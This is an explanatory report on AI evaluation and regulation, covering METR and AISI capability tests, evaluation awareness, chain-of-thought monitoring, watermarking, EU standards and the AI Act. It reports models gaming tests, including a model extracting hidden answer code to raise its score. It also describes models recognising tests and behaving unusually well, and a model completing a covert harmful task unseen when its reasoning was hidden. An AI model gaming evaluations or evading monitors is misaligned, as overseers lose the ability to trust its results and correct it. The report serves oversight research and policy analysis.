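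The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR expanded its set of 170 tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance. It had also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or a model could easily earn credit without doing the work.

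Next, the evaluators try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. Before the main test, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to adjust the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. A poor scaffold can make a strong model look weak. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old version of METR's testing software and 78 minutes with the new version.

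Test results also depend on the computing budget and the response format. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text) per task in its main set of hacking tests. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the results understate what the newest ones can do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the response format, so a model could pass a multiple-choice safety test and do worse when it has to write its own answers.

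To score a model, METR then runs each task six times, and software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. A company that planned to release a model in three weeks would have at most a week or two left to decide what the results meant.

METR turns the scores into a horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, then finding the length at which the predicted chance is 50%. But OpenAI describes its thresholds in words, so someone has to decide which score corresponds to them, and careful people could disagree.

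The last step is to infer a risk. In late 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The estimate supported that conclusion only in combination with METR's earlier judgement that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous through automated AI research or through a model spreading outside human control. METR saw no change in the new model's design or training that would alter this judgement.

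Inferring how a model will behave in the world from its test results is the least settled part of the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

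| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures is reasonable, because the model has not shown that it could do the task. But it might have succeeded honestly if it had been unable to cheat, so this treatment could underestimate it. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although an official responsible for cybersecurity would probably want to know that the model could break into the scoring system. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, although this option seems neutral. The upper bound of 11,400 hours is more than five years of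 full-time work.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Under the highest estimate, it could do half the jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks. A minister who saw only one of these estimates could conclude that little had changed or that there was an emergency, depending on which one it was.

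METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well have been right, but it rested on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI also had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

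METR found the model's cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and so would probably also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. This argument is sensible, but it makes a clean report hard for a regulator to interpret, since the model could be safe or the monitoring could have stopped working. METR thinks that no ordinary test before release can settle this, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

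### When the tests run out

Even if Sol had not cheated, METR would have struggled to measure it, because few of METR's tasks are long enough. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, estimating the times for the other 26. Long tasks are expensive to make, because checking that a task takes a week means paying a specialist, and preferably several, for a week.

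AISI reached the same limit in its hacking tests. The longest task in its main set takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

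Evaluators call a test saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. Tests can saturate quickly. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task in AISI's hacking challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. If Parliament had written a set of tests into law in early 2025, it would probably have needed to replace them by mid-2026.

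AISI is now building harder tests with active defences. These will help for a while, but an institute that keeps replacing its tests can no longer compare this year's models with last year's. AISI kept the token limit for this reason.

### What the Mythos tests established

AISI's evaluations of Mythos Preview were still among the most useful that any public body produced in this period. AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first exploration to full control. It estimates the full attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

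Mythos failed in a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether the model could attack the industrial part of the network, because it had got stuck in the office-computer part. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, so the April result was not a limit on what the model could do.

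AISI's tests support the conclusion that Mythos Preview can take over a small business system with weak defences if someone directs it and gives it network access. They do not establish that it would succeed against a bank, because the simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests also did not measure how many criminals would obtain such a model or want to use it.

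The advice that followed was modest, calling for security updates, access controls, and good logs. These measures would be worth taking even if AISI had overestimated the model. The institute's estimates of the pace of progress were harder to plan around. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that trend. A hospital that planned its security budget around the November figure would have had much less time than it expected.

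Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports some skeptics' argument that the alarm over Mythos went too far because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking tests. AISI's results do not rule this out. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, against 6 of 10 for the newer Mythos, and with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the two models are equal, two companies had a model with this ability rather than one, which should not reassure people defending networks.

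### Models that recognise a test

All of these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use. Researchers began to doubt this seriously in 2025. Evaluation awareness is their term for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which might change how it behaves.

Some of the evidence comes from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can train a simple statistical detector, called a probe, to look for a pattern in them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses this approach and also describes earlier research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often understood exactly what they were for.

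*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) extended the approach to 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In general, the larger the model, the better a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The title is too confident. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the pattern, on the grounds that they may have seen some test material in training. The researchers also could not examine the internals of the leading commercial models. The tendency may be real, but it is not a sound basis for forecasting how a much larger model will behave.

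The best-known case was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that during a somewhat clumsy test of whether it would flatter a user's political opinions, the model replied, "I think you're testing me". Anthropic stated in the system card, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, that the model recognised many of its alignment tests and then generally behaved "unusually well". If so, the tests may have made the model look safer than it was.

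One answer is to discard the runs in which a model mentions the test and look at the others. Anthropic pointed out that this works only if a model always mentions a test it has recognised. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, investigated whether six open models do. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 50%, and the best probe for each model scored above 70%. Yet a separate AI model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to prompts from an honesty test.

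The study shows that counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor way to find out what the model distinguishes internally, but not that the models silently changed their behaviour. A score just above 70% is modest. The probes may also have partly detected a difference in style, because the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones came from real conversations.

Evaluators already have to deal with this. Heidari and colleagues recount that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable. Declining was honest, but it left whoever decided on the release with one fewer independent opinion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that evaluation awareness "erodes trust in the validity of some assessments."

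A more promising response is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the evaluator removes users' identities from past conversations, has the new model write the next reply, and checks the result. A real conversation gives the model fewer hints that it is being tested, and evaluators don't have to think of every possible failure in advance. The method is harder to apply to agents, because the evaluator may have to rebuild the files and websites that the earlier agent was using. It also favours developers, because they hold the conversations and an outside body such as AISI would have to ask for them, as it already has to ask for the models.

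### Reading a model's reasoning and its internal states

When a model's behaviour in a test might mislead, an evaluator can look at how the model reached its answer. The easiest way is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they respond. Another AI model can do most of this reading, so a company can monitor far more work than its staff could alone.

A model's written reasoning is much better for revealing a problem than for ruling one out. If a model writes that it plans to hide a mistake from the user, the evaluator has good evidence that something is wrong, even if the final answer looks fine. If the reasoning shows no problem, the model may have left out whatever led it to the answer. Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that a model's reasoning is often misleading, though generally within limits that still make it useful. The company had no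 good test of how faithful the reasoning was, because its older tests relied on forms of misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw. It reviewed samples of reasoning from training, found no clearly misleading cases, and expected Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be reasonably faithful.

An experiment in the same system card suggests how much protection monitoring a model's reasoning can give. Researchers told the model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one at the same time without arousing a monitor's suspicion. The model succeeded 1.5% of the time when the monitor could see its reasoning, and Anthropic attributed even those successes to errors by the monitor. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the model succeeded 43% of the time. The model was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it would try this unprompted. But a company that relies on this kind of monitoring would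 lose much of its protection if the reasoning stopped being informative.

Evaluators can also examine the activations directly. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5's internal states at different stages of training and found that its representations of being in a test had grown stronger. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Heidari and colleagues did this with four of their models, pushing the activations towards the "evaluation" side made the models write about being tested more often, so the pattern had some influence on their output. Pushing too hard made some of them produce empty or meaningless text.

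This can support a claim that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and sometimes that the distinction affects what it does. It is far from enough to show what a model is trying to achieve, and it requires access to the model's weights. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's full written reasoning from OpenAI but worked with the model through an online interface.

In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the first of these methods was becoming less reliable. The Astra system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In mid-2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

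OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, gave some reasons not to be alarmed. Most of the worrying evidence came from tests in which OpenAI staff had told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding a second meaning in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

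The simulation is somewhat encouraging, but its flags may have depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning. If so, a model that revealed less would have received fewer flags even if it behaved no better. METR had warned about almost exactly this situation in June. OpenAI itself concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment without relying on the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried about the precedent. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts feared that competitors would take the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher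 who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable could give up some performance while its rivals do not.

### Content credentials and watermarks

Other tools deal with what models produce. As synthetic media became harder for people to spot, technology companies hoped to identify it with machine-readable marks.

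Content credentials are the most widely backed approach. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open specification for them. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a camera, editing program or image generator attaches a set of statements, called a manifest, about where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The device or program digitally signs the manifest and ties it to the file's contents. Anyone with the right software can check that the signature is valid and that the file still matches the manifest.

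The match is exact, so it breaks easily. Taking a screenshot of a picture or changing its format removes the credentials, even though the picture looks the same. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that social media platforms also routinely strip them from uploaded files. A newspaper can rely on credentials when a photographer sends the original, but they are often gone by the time a picture has passed through two messaging apps.

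The generator or a later program adds a watermark by very slightly altering the pixels or sound. A detector looks for the resulting pattern, which can carry a code for finding a lost manifest. A third method, fingerprinting, adds nothing to the file. Software computes a short description of the content and looks for a match in a registry, so fingerprinting works only for registered material.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, compared openly available versions of both at a company called Original Pictures Technologies. The results are mixed:

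| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered image copies that a watermark or a fingerprint could identify | 69% |
| Altered images that the best fingerprint detected, allowing one false match in ten million comparisons | 75.5% |
| The same for the best fingerprint with a licence that permits commercial use | 65.0% |
| Unmarked images on which detectors for one watermark family, TrustMark, reported a mark | 5.9% to 15.3%, depending on the version |
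| Images whose standard ISCC fingerprint no longer matched after someone added a watermark | 62.0% |

So even with both methods together, nearly a third of the altered copies lost their history. False alarms may be a bigger problem. A platform that checked a million unmarked photographs with one of the TrustMark detectors would wrongly report a mark on between 59,000 and 153,000 of them. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend looking for a specific expected code instead. This helps a company that is checking for its own mark, but is less useful to a journalist who doesn't know which program made a picture. Adding one safeguard can also disable another, as the last row of the table shows.

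The watermark tests covered ordinary processing, such as compression and cropping, but not a determined attacker, so a platform facing organised fraud should expect worse results. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists image watermarks that survive more than 99% of common edits, while some text watermarks are fragile when a person rewords the passage. A short text has little room for a signal, so a watermark would probably be of little use in a two-line fraudulent message.

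Use of content credentials and watermarks has grown. Leica sold the first consumer camera with content credentials in October 2023, and Adobe has built them into its editing software. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), by 2026 OpenAI was combining credentials with Google's SynthID watermark, and Google was adding SynthID to the output of its main image generators. *AI Watermarking* (2026) still describes the marking of AI content as "limited but growing" and most common for images. In September 2026 C2PA's list of approved methods for recovering lost credentials contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints, and a checker who looks for only one of them will miss the others.

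Because some synthetic pictures carry no mark, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pictures on a website are synthetic, that half of these came from generators that add marks, and that 80% of the marks survive. A check would find 40 of the synthetic pictures and miss the other 60. If none of the 900 genuine photographs carries a mark, a viewer who assumes that all 960 unmarked pictures are real will be wrong about 60 of them. The missing mark lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic only from 10% to about 6%.

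She could reverse the rule and distrust everything without credentials. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that this would make sense only if people attached credentials to all content, genuine and synthetic, and all websites preserved them. Until then, the rule would cast doubt on nearly every genuine photograph, including a witness's only picture of a crime. A valid mark is evidence only of how someone made the file, so a genuine photograph of a flood with perfect credentials can still carry a caption that gives the wrong country and year.

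European law now requires providers to mark synthetic media, and from 2 December 2026 this requirement also covers systems that were on the market before August. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. But as Kazempourradi and colleagues point out, the law doesn't specify a method or a minimum performance, so a provider whose tools identify 69% of altered copies cannot tell from the text whether that is good enough.

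## Standards bodies and their timetable, 2023 to 2027

European legislators usually leave details, such as how accurate a detector must be, to technical standards, which are agreed specifications for things like the shape of a plug or the way to test a helmet. Committees of specialists from companies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups write these standards by consensus. Standards are normally voluntary, but a law can give companies a strong reason to follow them.

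The AI Act relies on standards for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. It requires providers of these systems to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, but it does not specify how. The committee writing the standards was supposed to finish by April 2025. By the start of December 2026, one of its standards had legal effect.

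### How a committee's text gains legal force

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including Britain. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Its standard on quality management, EN 18286, is the only one to have gone through the whole process.

| Step | Who acts | Dates for EN 18286 |
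|---|---|---|
| Request | The European Commission | May 2023, amended in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts whom the national bodies appoint to JTC 21 | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, which also collect comments from anyone interested | Opened on 30 October 2025 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC, normally after a formal vote of their members | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation in the EU's Official Journal | The Commission, after checking the text against the law | Applicable from 14 October 2026 |

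The request date comes from the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025), the enquiry date from iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*, and the last two dates from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules.

Citation turns the specification into a harmonised standard with legal effect. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that a company relying on a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity". Authorities assume that the company complies with the part of the law the standard covers.

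For example, a supplier of recruitment software that follows EN 18286 can presume that it meets Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The presumption does not cover the software's accuracy or its treatment of women, because other standards deal with those. The supplier could instead prove its compliance another way, but it would be less certain that a regulator would agree.

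### How the timetable slipped

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025. That month, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) warned of delays but predicted that drafts would go out for consultation over the summer. The first of the main drafts went out at the end of October. Around then the Commission was pressing for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

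Some delay was understandable because the work began before legislators had finished the Act. But the drafts were also poor. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, two months before the deadline, and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. If national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the organisations can now publish it without a formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. The disadvantage is that the committee leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version. If a consumer group found a flaw in the bias standard during the enquiry, the organisations could still publish the flawed text, and companies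 could rely on it until the committee revised it.

EN 18286 came out about six months before the catalogue's planned date of January 2027, so the measures may have helped. The other main standards were much further behind.

| Standard | Latest known step | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Cited, with legal effect since October 2026 | Published in July 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 | Not given |
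| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026, eight months late | January 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026, 15 months late | May 2027 |
| Transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-2 and -3) | Under development in July 2026 | Not given |
| Bias and datasets (prEN 18283 and 18284) | Under development in July 2026 | Not given |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Under development in July 2026 | Not given |

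The step for risk management comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The delays and planned dates for cybersecurity and logging come from iTeh Standards' June 2026 catalogue entries, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists the rest. It gives a total of 18 JTC 21 publications, including a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so the committee had been productive in areas that mattered less to the deadline.

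### How the delay moved the law

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 29 June, the Council of the European Union (2026), which represents the member states, approved a postponement that the European Parliament had already accepted. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

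In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blame both the missing standards and member states' delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. They say these problems together made compliance more burdensome than expected. A company could have complied without a standard, but it would have had to guess what a regulator would accept, and in some countries the regulator did not yet exist.

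The postponement could permanently affect some systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply falls under them only if its provider later changes its design significantly. (Systems for public authorities have a separate rule.) A recruitment program launched in October 2027 might therefore escape these duties as long as its design stays much the same, whereas under the original timetable they would have applied from launch.

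Legislators set the new dates without tying them to publication of the standards. This protects the public from another automatic delay but leaves companies little time to adopt the standards. If the logging standard comes out in May 2027 as planned, and citation takes three months as it did for EN 18286, companies will have about three months before the first date.

None of this postponed the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems, so even if the standards had been finished on time, they would not have included methods for testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

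### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework cover

Companies wanting guidance sooner could use two documents from 2023. One is ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards organisations, which specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation oversees its AI. About 130 British experts reviewed the drafts, according to *Standardising AI Webinar* (2025), a summary by the DRCF, the British regulators' forum.

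An organisation can pay an outside body to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier checks, for instance, that the organisation has made someone responsible for AI, assesses risks by a documented method, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds.

The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance and comes with no certificate. It divides risk management into four functions: governing by assigning responsibilities, mapping the context in which people will use a system, measuring the risks, and managing them by deciding which to treat first.

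Both documents concern the organisation's processes, and neither sets a level of hacking ability above which a company must hold a model back. The company described earlier found three weeks before release that its model could break into a practice network. It could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, record the finding in its risk register, have the right manager sign the assessment, and still release the model on schedule.

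Good processes can still prevent mistakes. A competent internal audit might have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, but a certificate does not guarantee that anyone looks for such gaps.

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable as the European quality management standard because its concept of risk and its overall aim were too different from those of the Act. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which may include profit and reputation, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A chatbot that makes a few lonely users more isolated might be a serious risk under the Act's definition but a small one under ISO's.

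### Standards for testing frontier models

Standards bodies have started work on testing. The Luxembourg data sheet lists a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, among the international projects still under development in July 2026. Other projects on the list cover the accuracy of language systems, the risks of generative AI, and the information that an incident report should contain. None of the major projects is specifically about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon. NIST had issued a second draft of guidance on the misuse of powerful models by January 2025, but the guidance is voluntary and does not require laboratories to run the same tests.

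Frontier evaluators follow methods that METR, AISI and the developers devised themselves. Assurance firms told the British regulators' forum in 2024 that they needed a more standardised approach.

A standard for frontier evaluations would probably work best if it governed how evaluators report results. It could require them to state how many attempts the model had, how much computation they allowed, which tools they provided and how they scored cheating. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, so a reader needs that information to interpret any single number. A standard that named particular tests would be easier to enforce but would quickly become obsolete.

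### How far capability moves while a committee works

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, and a standard takes *L* months to produce, that length doubles *L/d* times while the committee works. When the standard is finished, models can complete tasks 2^(*L/d*) times as long as when the work began.

Suppose a standard takes 24 months to develop, roughly what the Commission originally allowed. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, close to METR's estimate for the years since 2019, it will be about 11 times as long by the time the standard is finished. If it doubles every four months, which is closer to the recent pace, it will be 64 times as long.

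EN 18286 took almost 41 months from request to legal effect. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows 58-fold in that time. Doubling every four months gives a multiple of about 1,200, but this is an overstatement because progress was not that fast for the whole period. The change was large even during the delay alone. METR's time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months before the missed deadline, to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, measured before CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard.

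However, a model's danger also depends on what the task is, who is using the model and how well its targets can defend themselves, so a model that can work on a task for 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Some risks, such as a companion chatbot's effect on a lonely user, do not require long tasks.

Some standards also go out of date faster than others. A requirement to log what a system does is about as useful for a 16-hour agent as for a one-hour agent, and arguably more useful. A pass mark on hacking challenges would become obsolete much sooner, as AISI found when its tests became too easy for models. Process standards last longer partly because they specify so little about any particular model, so a committee that wants its standard to last five years has to leave the hardest judgements to others.

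Even processes can become outdated. Having a person approve each decision may work for a program that ranks 40 job applicants, but it would fail for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour.

### Who should settle questions of rights

Some choices in the European standards are not purely technical. Drafting a bias standard, for instance, may require choosing between conflicting measures of fairness. The British regulators' forum acknowledged that work on AI standards includes factors that are "fundamentally philosophical and societal".

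Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and meeting minutes. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical and do not regulate workers' rights.

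The Commission replied that companies have expertise the committee needs and are the main users of the standards. It also cited a JTC 21 questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. If accurate, this is good evidence against simple domination by industry. But "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and outsiders cannot check this because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

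A seat on the committee also does not guarantee influence. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) seminar, the trade union confederation said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part, and that it did not have 34 experts to send to the 34 national bodies whose votes count. It described its formal right to give an opinion as having "limited teeth". The EU pays the confederation an average of €366,000 a year for work on standards in all fields, not just AI.

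Defenders of the system can point out that elected and judicial bodies have final authority. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard or write its own specifications instead. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object after citation, and legislators can amend the Act. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in March 2024 it found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing them (Euronews, 2024).

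These controls are real, but they mostly apply after the committee has made its choices. The Commission's observers at JTC 21 can warn about conflicts with the Act but cannot vote. The Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, and it maintains that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts or minutes. A citizen may therefore read the finished bias standard without being able to find out who argued for its definition of fairness or who employed them.

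The Commission has a fair argument against applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, but that does not justify keeping the providers' names secret. In April 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, pressed the Commission on whether it could legally require more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she formally asked it to make the process more transparent, though her requests are not binding (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

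Delays weaken the Commission's strongest control over standards, its right to reject them. If a disappointing bias standard arrives in autumn 2027, the Commission could reject it and leave companies without a standard when the duties begin, or cite it and let them rely on a definition of fairness that the Commission doubts. The Commission could avoid that choice by writing its own specifications, but in February 2026 it had no plans to start.

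## Binding law in the European Union and the United States, 2025 and 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 without having to wait for the standards committees, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The United States still had no comparable federal statute in December 2026, so California and New York had passed their own laws. All three laws make developers disclose more about their most powerful models, but only the European one lets officials take a model off the market.

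### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's 2026 marked-up copy of the Act). It therefore binds OpenAI in San Francisco as well as Mistral AI in Paris.

A developer's duties depend largely on how much computation went into training. The European Commission measures this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Under its *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The model's provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models can be exempt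 from some of these duties.

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that the law presumes such a risk above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also designate a smaller model it judges equally significant. Open-source developers get no exemption for models with systemic risk.

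A provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the office can receive notice before the model exists.

### Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate the model, including by organised attempts to find its weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

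The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

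Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it is not bound by the code, but it must still comply with the Act.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each new model before releasing it. It must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with the shortest limit for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the chapter subjects them to a regulator's review. Each company still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can now challenge.

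### What the Commission can do since August 2026

In the first year the European Commission could ask questions but not compel answers. It relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* still describes as its "first tool of choice". If the dialogues fail, the Commission can now demand information or order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

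The Commission can also require access to a model in order to evaluate it. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, spells out what this can include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while using it
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

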